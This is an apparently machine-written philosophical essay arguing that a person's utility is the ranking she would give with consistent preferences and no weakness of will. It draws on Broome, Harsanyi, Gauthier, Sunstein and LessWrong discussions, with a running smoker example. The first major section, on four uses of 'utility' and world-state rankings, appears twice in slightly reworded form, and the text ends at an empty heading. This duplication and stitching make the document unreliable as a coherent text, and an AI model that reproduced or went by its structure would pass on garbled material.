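# Utility as the Ranking an Ideally Consistent and Strong-Willed Agent Would Give

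## What "utility" can mean, and the proposal

Utility is a measure of how good or desirable an outcome is, usually from the standpoint of a particular person. In ethics, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most utility, summed over everyone. Economists and decision theorists use utility to describe choice, and hold that a rational agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility. The two groups mostly have different quantities in mind.

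In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how its meaning changed. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure, and W. S. Jevons brought that definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the benefit itself, so that a person's utility meant her own good. Economists now also use the word in a technical sense, which Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, sharply distinguishes from the older one. In the technical sense, one thing by definition has more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. This definition doesn't imply that what she prefers is good for her. Broome would like philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good, since "good" and "wellbeing" already mean that.

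The technical meaning also has a weakness, because real preferences are often muddled and people often act against them. One proposal therefore identifies utility with the ranking a person would give if her preferences were consistent and she were strong-willed.

### World-states, rankings and numbers

What the person ranks, on this proposal, are world-states: complete ways the world could be, including its history. That sounds extravagant, but coarser objects cause trouble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, has the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. If utility attaches to mugs, Emily contradicts herself. If it attaches to states of the world she need not, because having the blue mug after giving up a red one differs from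 simply having the blue mug, and she may care about the difference. (The same move has a cost. Describe world-states finely enough and almost no pattern of choice will count as inconsistent.)

Suppose a smoker judges that it would be better to quit but keeps smoking anyway. Let Q be the world-state in which she quits this year and S the one in which she carries on. Q and S share the same past and differ only in whether she quits and what follows from that. In a third world-state, C, she cuts down to one cigarette a day.

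A preference ranking orders world-states from better to worse by the agent's own standards. A utility function assigns higher numbers to higher-ranked states. If the smoker ranks Q above C and C above S, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. These numbers are ordinal, which means that only their order is meaningful, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function.

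Not every set of preferences has such numbers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains, the preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two states the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as D, she also finds A at least as good as D. Suppose the smoker prefers Q to S. She also prefers S to C, because one cigarette a day seems to her to bring all of the craving without any comfort, but she prefers C to Q, because one a day seems harmless compared with giving up for good. A utility function would need u(Q) > u(S) > u(C) > u(Q), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself.

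With cardinal numbers, the sizes of the differences matter as well as the order. The usual way to get them is to ask about gambles, a method that Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944. We set u(S) = 0 and u(Q) = 1, then offer the smoker a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields Q with probability p and S otherwise. We adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, then u(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If her preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, this procedure fixes her utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Any other function that represents her preferences in the same way has the form au + b, with a positive. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 5 changes the three values to 5, 13 and 15, but the step from C to Q is still a quarter of the step from S to C. Squaring the original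 values would keep the order but change that ratio.

The numbers come from her attitude to gambles, so their ratio need not measure how much better off she would be, though Broome thinks many economists have read it that way. If an hour's enjoyment for certain is better for her than an even chance of two hours or none, her cardinal utility will not rise in proportion to her good.

### Four uses of the word

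Utility can mean pleasure, as it did for Bentham. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this "experienced utility" and argue, against most economists, that researchers can measure it. To find the utility of a period, they add up the pleasure of each moment, counting later moments as much as earlier ones. How this ranks Q and S depends on the facts of the smoker's life, but not on her own opinion about whether to quit. Suppose quitting reduces her pleasure by three units a day for 90 days, then increases it by a tenth of a unit a day from then on. After the 90 days she has lost 270 units, and she needs another 2,700 days, a little over seven years, to regain them. Leaving aside any extra years of life, Q ranks above S if she lives past that point, and S ranks above Q if she doesn't.

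Some people suspect that every other use of "utility" reduces to this one. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out the argument that the world affects your decisions only through the state of your mind, so you must be choosing between anticipated experiences. This confuses what a person uses to decide with what she is deciding about. The smoker can consult only her beliefs about her daughter's lungs, but she is worried about the lungs themselves.

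A different use ties utility to choice. When the economist Friedman says in *Utility* that an apple has more utility to him than an orange, he means that he will take the apple if given the choice. He expects choice and happiness to go together fairly closely, but he does not equate them. The theory of revealed preference makes this idea exact. In its simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way, without referring to mental states. The smoker could quit but smokes, so by this standard S has more utility for her than Q, even though she thinks otherwise.

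Kahneman and colleagues describe a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They have equal "decision utility" for him but different experienced utility. People with ordinary memories show a milder version of this. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for a randomly selected half. The added minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad. These researchers find that people generally choose by memory. If so, choice is a poor guide to total pleasure even in someone with a perfectly strong will.

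Applying the choice standard to world-states also raises a problem, because nobody has ever been offered a world-state. The smoker chooses to light a cigarette, and to infer how she ranks Q and S, an observer has to add the smoker's beliefs about what smoking leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as one of the main arguments against treating preferences as mere summaries of choice. I find no way around it for objects as large as complete histories, because no action could decide between most of the pairs in the ranking.

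## What "utility" can mean, and the proposal

Utility is a measure of how good or desirable an outcome is, usually from a particular person's standpoint. In ethics, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most utility, summed over everyone. Economists and decision theorists use utility to describe choice, and hold that a rational agent picks whatever has the highest expected utility. The two groups mostly use the word for different quantities.

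In ordinary English, "utility" means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how its meaning changed. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, narrowed it to an object's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure, and W. S. Jevons brought this definition into economics in the 1870s. Later economists used the word for the benefit itself, so that a person's utility meant her own good. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome sharply distinguishes this meaning from a technical one, also used in economic theory, that defines one thing as having more utility than another for a person if and only if she prefers it. This definition doesn't imply that what she prefers is good for her. Broome would like philosophers to stop using "utility" for a person's good altogether, since "good" and "wellbeing" already have that meaning.

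The technical meaning has a weakness too, because real preferences are often muddled and people often act against them. One proposal therefore identifies utility with the ranking a person would give if her preferences were consistent and she were strong-willed.

### World-states, rankings and numbers

What the person ranks, on this proposal, are world-states: complete ways the world could be, including its history. That sounds extravagant, but coarser objects cause trouble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes on decision theory, has the example of Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, picks the red more or less arbitrarily, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. If utility attaches to mugs, Emily contradicts herself. If it attaches to states of the world she need not, because having the blue mug after giving up a red one differs from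 simply having the blue mug, and she may care about the difference. (The same move has a cost. Describe world-states finely enough and almost no pattern of choice will count as inconsistent.)

Suppose a smoker judges that it would be better to quit but keeps smoking anyway. Let Q be the world-state in which she quits this year and S the one in which she carries on. Q and S share the same past and differ only in whether she quits and what follows from that. Let C be a third world-state, in which she cuts down to one cigarette a day.

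A preference ranking orders world-states from better to worse by the agent's own standards. A utility function assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for higher-ranked states. If the smoker ranks Q above C and C above S, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her ranking, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. These numbers are ordinal, meaning that only their order carries information, so any transformation that preserves the order gives an equally good utility function.

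According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferences can be represented by such numbers only if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two states, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as D, she finds A at least as good as D. Suppose the smoker prefers Q to S, and S to C (one cigarette a day) because she thinks C would bring all the craving without any of the comfort. Yet she also prefers C to Q, because one a day seems harmless compared with giving up for good. A utility function would then need u(Q) > u(S) > u(C) > u(Q), which is impossible because u(Q) would have to be greater than itself.

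Cardinal utilities also represent the relative sizes of the differences between options. The usual way to get them, which Frank Ramsey pioneered in the 1920s and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined in 1944, is to ask about gambles. For the smoker who ranks C between S and Q, we can set u(S) = 0 and u(Q) = 1. We then offer her a choice between C for certain and a gamble that yields Q with probability p and S otherwise, and adjust p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.8, then u(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If her preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, this procedure fixes her utility function up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so any other function that represents those preferences in the same way has the form au + b, with a positive. For example, multiplying by 10 and adding 5 changes the values for S, C and Q to 5, 13 and 15, but the step from C to Q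 is still a quarter of the step from S to C. Squaring the original values would keep the order but change that ratio.

The numbers in the ratio come from her attitude to gambles, so the ratio may not measure how much better off she would be, though Broome thinks many economists have read it that way. If an hour's enjoyment for certain is better for her than an even chance of two hours or none, her cardinal utility may not increase in proportion to her good.

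### Four uses of the word

Bentham himself meant pleasure by "utility". Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, call this "experienced utility" and argue, against the prevailing view in economics, that researchers can measure it. Their rule is to add up the pleasure of each moment over a period, giving later moments the same weight as earlier ones. How this ranks Q and S depends on the facts of the smoker's life, not on her own opinion about whether to quit. Suppose that, compared with continuing to smoke, quitting lowers her pleasure by three units a day for 90 days and then raises it by a tenth of a unit a day. She is 270 units down after three months and needs another 2,700 days, a little over seven years, to make up the loss. Leaving aside any extra years of life, Q ranks above S if she lives longer than that, and below S if she doesn't.

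Some people suspect that every other use reduces to this one. *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, sets out the argument that the world affects your decisions only through the state of your mind, so you must be choosing between anticipated experiences. This confuses the beliefs a person uses to decide with the things she is deciding about. The smoker can consult only her beliefs about her daughter's lungs, but she is worried about the lungs themselves.

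Economists more often tie utility to choice. When Friedman, in *Utility*, writes that an apple has more utility to him than an orange, he means that he will take the apple if given the choice. He expects choice and happiness to go together fairly closely, but he does not equate them. The theory of revealed preference makes the link between utility and choice precise. In its simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference this way, without reference to mental states. The smoker could quit but smokes, so by this standard S has more utility for her than Q, even though she thinks otherwise.

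In an example from Kahneman and colleagues, a man with profound amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His "decision utility" is the same for both, even though his experienced utility is lower with the one that shocks him. People with ordinary memories show a milder version of this gap. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a random half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, though for many patients less painful than what came before, and this group remembered the whole procedure as less bad. People generally go by memory when they decide which of several episodes to repeat, so choice can be a poor guide to total pleasure even in someone whose will is perfectly strong.

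The choice standard is also hard to apply to world-states, because nobody chooses one directly. The smoker chooses to light a cigarette, and to infer how she ranks Q and S, an observer has to add her beliefs about what smoking leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this dependence on belief as an important argument against reducing preferences to choices. The argument is especially strong for complete histories, since most of the ranking concerns pairs that no action of hers could decide between.

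A third candidate is the agent's own judgement of what is best. Preference in this sense is a state of mind, a comparative evaluation, while a choice is an action, so an agent can prefer one option and choose another. The smoker judges Q better, so Q has more utility, and by smoking she fails to act on her judgement. Philosophers call such failures akrasia, or weakness of will. Under the choice standard they are impossible, because whatever she does counts as what she preferred. Not all decision theorists define utility by the agent's judgement, though. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, utility covers everything that motivates the agent, including bodily cravings and unconscious motives. The smoker's craving then counts along with her resolutions, and her behaviour suggests that S has the higher total.

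Judgement can be circular, as in the example with C, and then no utility function represents it. It can also change within a day. These defects motivate the remaining use of "utility", as the ranking the agent would give in an ideal state of mind. The smoker would presumably rank Q above S in that state, since she already judges Q better and the ideal state removes what stops her from acting on that judgement. But if her preferences are circular, at least one of them must change, and it might be her preference for Q over S.

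### Hedons and utilons

In 2009 contributors to LessWrong argued about this using two invented units, the "hedon" for pleasure and the "utilon" for value. The post that began the discussion imagines a bargain in which someone doubles your hedons, kills five people in rural China, and wipes your memory of the deal. The writer would refuse, and lasting guilt can't be the reason, because the memory would be gone. So people value things besides their own pleasure. One reader asked how far to trust the writer's prediction, since it is flattering and the offer will never come. That's a fair question, but it's about what people would choose, and someone who took the deal could still judge it the worse option.

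The same post described akrasia as maximising hedons at the expense of utilons. Readers objected that they did not much enjoy their own akrasia. People who put off their homework often feel worse than if they had done it, and they know this from experience. If that is right, the procrastinator maximises neither pleasure nor value, and his behaviour needs a separate explanation.

The confusion was worst over a card game in which each card has a 90% chance of doubling your utility and a 10% chance of killing you, which counts as zero. Anyone who maximises expected utility must draw, since 0.9 × 2u is greater than u, and the same reasoning applies to every later card. If you draw one card a second, your chance of surviving the first minute is about 0.2%. Some participants thought that rationality required them to keep drawing, and others took the game as proof that something was wrong with the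 idea of utility.

One of them worked out that the answer depends on what doubles. Let V be how much a person values a given history, and let f be the function whose expectation her choices maximise. If each card doubles f, she draws every time, but this follows trivially from the definition of f. If each card doubles V, her choice depends on how f relates to V. Suppose f = ln(V + 1) and V is 1,000. Drawing has an expected f of 0.9 × ln 2,001, or about 6.84, while stopping gives ln 1,001, or about 6.91, so she doesn't draw. If she started from V = 1, she would draw nine cards and then stop. Much of the disagreement came from people using "utility" to mean sometimes V and sometimes f.

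By then a reader had asked what a utilon is. It can't be whatever we maximise, because what people actually maximise, if anything, includes a lot of failure that they don't want. Defining it as whatever we say we are maximising is worse, since people adjust their answers to look good. Defining it by which of two futures we would prefer is at least a definition, but the reader worried that small and apparently irrelevant changes in the present might swing a person's preferences over the whole future.

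Another participant answered by separating four ways of attaching numbers to histories: by how they make us feel, by how we value them for our own sake, by how we value them impartially, and by what we would choose. The word "judgement" covers both the second and the third. The smoker might think S better for herself but Q better overall, because of her daughter. Her own ranking takes both into account, so it need not be a ranking of her well-being.

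Choices reflect weakness of will, and stated preferences may contradict each other. A natural response is to keep preference as the basis of utility and correct for these faults.

### The proposal

Stated exactly, it comes to this:

> World-state A has more utility for an agent than world-state B if and only if the agent would rank A above B if her preferences were consistent and she were free of akrasia.

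The proposal's three parts are the ranking, the consistency condition and the no-akrasia condition. The ranking as stated is ordinal, so it puts Q above S without showing how far above. Cardinal utilities would require the ideal agent to rank gambles over world-states as well. The ideal agent is also ranking worlds for the ordinary smoker to live in, so although she feels no pull towards cigarettes herself, she has to give proper weight to the weeks of withdrawal in Q.

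Consistency means meeting formal conditions on preferences, such as having no cycles, though the exact list is disputed. Completeness is hard to count as a consistency condition, because a person with no view on how two world-states compare has a gap in her preferences, which is hardly a contradiction. The requirement that the agent be free of akrasia clearly matters if the ranking consists in what she would choose. It is harder to see why it matters if the ranking consists in what she would judge, since the smoker's judgement was sound all along.

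Neither condition requires knowledge. Richard Arneson's "ideally considered preferences", which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, are those a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with full pertinent information and no errors of reasoning. The proposal here requires much less. A smoker who has never heard that smoking causes cancer could satisfy both conditions and rank S above Q.

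The biconditional also does not settle which side explains the other. The philosopher Wedgwood treats utility as a measure of an agent's preferences. He contrasts this with a view he finds in Lara Buchak's work, on which utility corresponds to a real mental state and preferences are merely a way to discover it. Someone who held that view could accept the biconditional and regard the ideal ranking as very good evidence of utility. The proposal makes the stronger claim that utility consists in this ranking.

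That claim requires the ideal ranking to be well-defined. The ideal state has to be specified, including which conditions count as consistency. The agent also has to be someone who would produce a ranking in that state, and there has to be only one ranking she would produce. The ranking can differ from person to person, and nobody has to be able to find out what it is. The proposal is in trouble only if there is no fact about what the smoker would prefer in the ideal state.

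There might not be a single ranking that an ideally consistent agent would give. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a person who can't say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. Perhaps she has a preference that reflection would uncover. Perhaps reflection could settle it either way, or perhaps the two losses can't be compared and no amount of reflection would settle it. The proposal requires the first possibility to be true.

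Uniqueness can fail in a much more ordinary case. The smoker discussed earlier has circular preferences: she prefers Q to S, S to C, and C to Q. To become consistent, she has to give up at least one of these preferences, but consistency doesn't determine which. If she reverses her preference for C over Q, her ranking is Q, S, C. If she reverses Q over S instead, it is S, C, Q, and if she reverses S over C, it is C, Q, S. Each change keeps two of her three original preferences but puts a different world-state on top. Unless something else about the ideal state selects one of these rankings, there is no single ranking she would give, and so no answer to whether quitting has more utility for her than smoking.

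## The case for a consistent and strong-willed ranking

Anyone who bases utility on preference has to deal with circular preferences somehow. A defender of the proposal can argue that people's uncorrected choices and statements about what they want are a worse guide than the idealized ranking, because both go wrong in ways that the people themselves would admit.

Some choices go wrong through ignorance. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi describes Ron, who has a bad case of pneumonia. Drug A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for drug B because he wrongly believes it is the best, when it won't work on his type of pneumonia. If utility follows choice, B has more utility for Ron than A. Other choices are impulsive, as when someone agrees to a plan and regrets it a moment later. Others contradict each other. In *Rationality, Value, and Preference*,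 Baier (1988) imagines preferring an apple to a pear, a pear to a peach and a peach to an apple, and paying a cent for each exchange. After three trades, he has the fruit he started with and has lost three cents.

The philosopher Robert Brandom (2011) points out in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* that an economist who defines preference by choice can't even call this trader irrational. On that definition, people have preferences only where their choices maximise something. The trader's choices maximise nothing, so he has no preferences about fruit, and lacking a preference isn't irrational.

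Asking people what they want introduces other errors. The review of *Practical Rationality and Preference* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Karen, who says she would rather read philosophy than watch television, but night after night watches television with her philosophy books closed beside her. The reviewer concludes that Karen really prefers television, which seems right. Harsanyi also says that some people claim to have certain tastes because those tastes are fashionable, and may end up not knowing what they really like.

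### Three neighbouring standards

Several writers have responded by counting only preferences that pass some test. Harsanyi's best-known version is in a 1977 essay, which Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). A person's "manifest" preferences are those her behaviour shows, which may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. Her "true" preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi defines utility by true preferences, but he excludes sadistic and other antisocial preferences even when they are true.

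Harsanyi's test only roughly matches the proposal's two conditions, consistency and strength of will. Careful reasoning would expose a cycle in a ranking, but it would also expose mistakes of inference that leave the ranking consistent. The right state of mind excludes the smoker's craving and also the rage in which someone sincerely judges that revenge is best, though a person who acts on that judgement isn't weak-willed. Unlike the proposal, the test requires knowledge of all the relevant facts, which puts Harsanyi alongside Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and other full-information theorists.

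Harsanyi comes closer to the proposal when he discusses drug addiction. Suppose an addict decides, after careful reflection, that he would be much better off without the drug, but seldom has the willpower to resist it. Harsanyi treats this decision as the addict's real preference if the addict seems serious about it, for instance because he seeks medical help. If the addict reflects just as carefully and decides to keep the habit, Harsanyi accepts that too. Most patients in great pain at the end of their lives would presumably choose to keep taking painkillers, but Freud refused strong ones in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly, even in torment. Harsanyi takes no view on which choice is right.

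In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) needs a similar test for a theory that derives morality from agreement among rational, self-interested people. He rejects the purely behavioural view of preference and holds that preferences also have an attitudinal side, which shows in what people say rather than what they choose. A preference is "considered" when the two sides agree and it is stable under experience and reflection. Considered preferences must also be coherent, which means complete, transitive and orderly enough over gambles to give cardinal utilities.

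Coherence is a consistency condition, and requiring an agent's words and choices to agree rules out weakness of will. Requiring experience and reflection goes beyond the proposal, though it is much less demanding than requiring knowledge of all the relevant facts. A diner may have consistent preferences and a strong will but still order a poor wine because he has never tasted a better match for his dinner.

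Gauthier's test is the closest of these standards to the proposal, but it gives a different result for the smoker who judges that she should quit. As Baier reads him, Gauthier requires only that choice and attitude agree, and either may change to match the other. The smoker could pass by quitting or by deciding that smoking is fine after all. Until she does one or the other, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gauthier thinks there is no answer about which preference it would be rational for her to satisfy. The proposal does give an answer, because it removes her weakness of will and keeps her judgement. That is an advantage if her judgement represents what she wants, but it is an extra assumption that Gauthier avoids.

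Both views are very permissive about what a person may want. In a passage that appears in Crawl Across the Ocean's *19. Morals By Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, Gauthier says that someone who ignores the future because she has never thought about it chooses irrationally, but he finds nothing irrational in someone who has thought it through and decided to ignore it. So a smoker who has considered her old age and doesn't care about it could rank smoking above quitting without being inconsistent or weak-willed. Gauthier even endorses Hume's claim that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A defender of the proposal must also accept Hume's claim, provided that the person's other preferences are consistent with that one.

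The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein apply a similar idea to public policy. They recommend "nudges", such as reminders, warnings and defaults, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Many of these nudges are meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares them to a GPS device, which finds the route better than the driver can but lets the driver choose the destination.

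One of Sunstein's examples is Ted, who wishes he had never started smoking and can't quit. The government puts graphic pictures of lung cancer on cigarette packets. Ted can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad. Thaler and Sunstein would describe him as a "planner" who wants to stop and a "doer" who keeps lighting up, and the pictures strengthen the planner. Removing Ted's weakness of will would have the same effect, so the proposal covers his case completely.

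The consistent and strong-willed ranking doesn't obviously cover Meredith, who wants to lose weight and has no serious problem with self-control. She chooses lower-calorie meals once restaurants start printing calories on their menus. She had lacked information, but only about how to reach a goal she already had. Thaler and Sunstein have sometimes required much more than this. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, quotes a 2003 formulation of theirs that refers to the preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. In the later paper, Sunstein asks whether to use people's actual judgements or fully informed ones, and most of his examples use the actual ones.

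Cases like Ted's may be common. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, large or small. About 70% agreed that they did (55% only "somewhat"), 22% disagreed and 8% were neutral. The question was easy to agree with because it began with the statement that many people believe they have such an issue. Sunstein calls the test preliminary, but it suggests that many people see some of their own choices as failures without an expert telling them so.

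### Why stop at two conditions

The main argument for requiring only consistency and strength of will starts from what Harsanyi calls preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants and preferences are the only ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for her. People sometimes want things that are bad for them, but Harsanyi thinks this can only mean that what they are now trying to get conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

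If that is right, any correction of someone's preferences or behaviour must be based on a conflict within her own attitudes, or between them and what she does. Circular preferences conflict with one another, and a weak-willed act conflicts with the agent's own judgement. Correcting these conflicts doesn't require anyone to decide on the smoker's behalf that health matters more than pleasure. If she is a consistent and resolute smoker, there is nothing to correct. She therefore remains the authority on what is good by her own standards, even though she may be wrong about what her present muddled preferences imply.

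Someone could think that a smoker's own ranking settles what has utility for her and still support putting warning pictures on her cigarette packs, because the ranking doesn't give her a right to be left alone. Sunstein accepts that nudges are paternalistic, and defends them as paternalism about means.

Unlike inconsistency or weakness of will, ignorance about means doesn't distort a person's ranking of world-states, so the proposal doesn't need to correct for it. Ron wants to recover, and telling him about drug A would help him do so. But he already prefers a world in which he takes A and gets better to one in which he takes B and stays ill. His mistake is about which of these worlds he would get by asking for B. The same is true of Meredith, and of anyone else who is ignorant only about means. Harsanyi had to add information partly because he was also considering preferences over things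 like medicines.

The reply works less well for a smoker who has never heard that smoking causes cancer. Suppose the world-state in which she carries on smoking includes a tumour, but she ranks it above quitting because she imagines it without one. A defender can say that her values need no correction, because she has mistakenly ranked a different, happier world-state. But to rank the real one, she must first know about everything in it that she would care about, which is already a lot of knowledge. The two conditions are therefore enough only if presenting her with a world-state includes telling her what happens in it.

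Fumagalli, following the philosopher David Sobel, argues that consistency alone doesn't ensure that people prefer what is actually better for them. A defender of preference autonomy will ask what "actually better" means if it isn't just another person's opinion. The smoker's case is easy to answer, because once she heard about the tumour she would probably say herself that her ranking had been wrong.

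Michael Philips, in *Preference Satisfaction and the Good*, doubts that philosophers can put any conditions on preferences without losing what made them attractive. Part of the attraction is that nobody has to defend a list of true goods, and that stock car racing can be as good as poetry. He argues that if only rational preferences count, rationality must be good. And if philosophers can argue that rationality is good, they can argue the same for happiness or the development of talents.

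This objection has some force against Harsanyi, but much less against the proposal. The proposal requires consistency because circular preferences don't amount to a ranking, and it requires freedom from akrasia because an akratic person's behaviour misrepresents her ranking. Neither condition has to be good for anyone, and a person with a few harmless cycles in her preferences may have an excellent life.

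### Pleasure and lists of goods

Hedonism avoids most of these complications, since circular preferences and weakness of will don't affect its definition of utility. Harsanyi grants that hedonists can easily define an irrational want as one whose object has no real ability to produce pleasure.

Philips describes a case that is awkward for the proposal. Some very depressed people want above all to stay in bed and be left alone, and won't even deal with their health problems because it is too much trouble. Their preferences may be consistent, and they may be doing what they judge best. By the proposal's standard, staying in bed then has more utility for them than being healthy and walking through the woods. A hedonist can reject that conclusion if the walk would bring these people more pleasure.

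Harsanyi objects to hedonism on the familiar ground that people want things besides their own pleasure. They want real love and respect, for example, and wouldn't settle for an illusion that felt exactly the same. Pleasure also often depends on an existing desire, as when fans enjoy a victory because they wanted their team to win. But hedonists can accept these examples and still deny that the other things people want make their own lives better.

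The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's reasons for replacing actual preferences with informed ones should also have led him to replace informed preferences with happiness. Ng considers people who want others to do well even when it makes them no happier themselves. If a mother wants this for her son, adding up everyone's preferences counts his welfare once for him and again for her. This double counting is a problem for anyone who adds utilities together, but it doesn't cast doubt on the claim that she ranks the world in which he does well above the one in which he doesn't.

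Objective list theories challenge the agent's authority more sharply, because they hold that certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, make a life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. G. E. Moore had earlier held a similar view, measuring utility by mental states of intrinsic worth, like those involved in friendship or the appreciation of art. Harsanyi objects that Moore gave no clear way to tell which mental states have this worth. He also doesn't see how anyone could prove that people ought to pursue only these states, given that they pursue other things.

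The best reason to want a list is that people can fail to desire something valuable. In their introduction, Sen and Williams give the example of a person under a severely oppressive regime who lacks the courage to desire freedom, or has never had the experience that would lead him to desire it. The proposal's two conditions don't help him. A weak-willed person judges freedom best but fails to pursue it, whereas this man doesn't desire it at all, so his lack of courage isn't weakness of will, although it sounds similar. Learning more about life elsewhere or a change of regime might change his mind, but someone with freedom on her list can say that he is badly off without waiting for either.

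The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that such lists seem to require facts about value that are independent of anyone's desires, and that they don't fit the way people try to improve their desires. People do this by finding out where their desires came from and what acting on them would lead to, and then checking that the desires cohere. This is a fair description of careful deliberation, but it is little help to someone who has never thought to question their desires.

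An account of value can reject preference as its basis without requiring a mysterious realm of value. Philips suggests that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so different things are good for sharks, ants and people, and that thinking carefully helps people find out what suits them. Gauthier takes the reverse view in the passages the blog quotes, writing that "What is good is good ultimately because it is preferred".

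Part of this dispute disappears if utility and well-being are different things. The man under the oppressive regime may really rank a quiet life above a free one by his own standards, and a theory of his utility should reflect that. But Sen and Williams have the stronger case about how well his life is going.

### A gap and a hidden fact

The proposal assumes that people's preferences can differ from their choices, as when the smoker prefers to quit but still smokes. Brandom supports this by comparing preferences with beliefs. People show their beliefs both in what they do and in what they say, and the two sometimes differ, so it would be odd if preferences showed only in choices.

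Someone who trusts behaviour more than speech can still accept that a person's choices sometimes differ from their preferences. The reviewer who thinks Karen prefers television also thinks that behaviour alone can reveal weakness of will, as when a dieter alternates between fasts and binges. We can infer what the dieter prefers from this pattern, though not from any single meal.

It is harder to tell the smoker from Karen, since each says one thing and does another. Harsanyi's test of whether the person seeks help would often distinguish them, because a smoker who keeps going back to a clinic has done something Karen hasn't. But the test can fail, since a smoker who is too ashamed to see a doctor may want to quit as much as anyone.

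The ideal ranking also belongs to a state that the agent may never be in. Harsanyi calls informed preferences "theoretical constructs" because nobody can observe them directly. Philips doubts that they are preferences at all. He imagines a child in a remote village in New Guinea who doesn't know what Montana or a ranch is, but who would prefer life on a ranch in Montana if she knew enough. He says that if she ended up there and did well, this would not be because the move satisfied a preference she already had.

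The smoker is much closer to her ideal self than this child is. But a complete ranking includes an enormous number of world-states she has never considered, and for most of those she is in the child's position. Fumagalli, who defends informed preferences, lists as one of the main objections to them that they presuppose a rational agent hidden inside the real person.

There also has to be a fact about the ideal ranking when a person's preferences depend on how her options are presented. In one of Sunstein's examples, a woman called Mary prefers a cheap "Bronze" health plan with a high deductible when she is enrolled in it by default. In a nearly identical world where the default is the more expensive and more comprehensive "Gold" plan, she prefers Gold. Sunstein admits that his standard doesn't favor either default, since Mary would approve of either, and he turns to evidence about her welfare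 instead. A defender of the proposal can't settle the matter that way, because on the proposal Mary's utility consists in her ranking. She isn't inconsistent or weak-willed in either world, so there has to be some further fact about which plan she would rank higher.

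## The case for adding full knowledge, and whether any mind could have it

A thirsty man picks up a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. His preferences are consistent, and he isn't weak-willed, since he judges that drinking is best and drinks. A LessWrong post that crazy88 co-wrote uses this example to explain why many philosophers appeal to what people would want with full information rather than what they actually want. Loeb (1995) begins a critique of such theories with a similar example of a poisoned glass.

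The glass case by itself poses little problem for the proposal because the man, like Ron with his pneumonia drugs, is mistaken only about means. A harder case is a person who misjudges a world-state even after hearing what it contains. Suppose S, the world in which the smoker keeps smoking, ends with ten years of emphysema, and she is told this and believes it. But she has never struggled for breath, so she imagines something like being winded after a long flight of stairs, and she still ranks S above Q. More description may not help, because she lacks a sense of what those years would be like. On the full-information view, the ideal agent must therefore know all the relevant facts and also appreciate them vividly.

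Loeb thinks such theories appeal to people because they seem to satisfy two intuitions. The motivational intuition is that whatever is good for a person should be able to move her. The epistemic intuition is that desires based on ignorance are a bad guide to what is good for her. Tying her good to the desires she would have if she knew more appears to respect both, but Loeb argues that no single theory can. The two might conflict because the more a theorist adds to what the ideal smoker knows and feels, the less reason there is to expect her desires to move the actual smoker.

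### From foresight to advice

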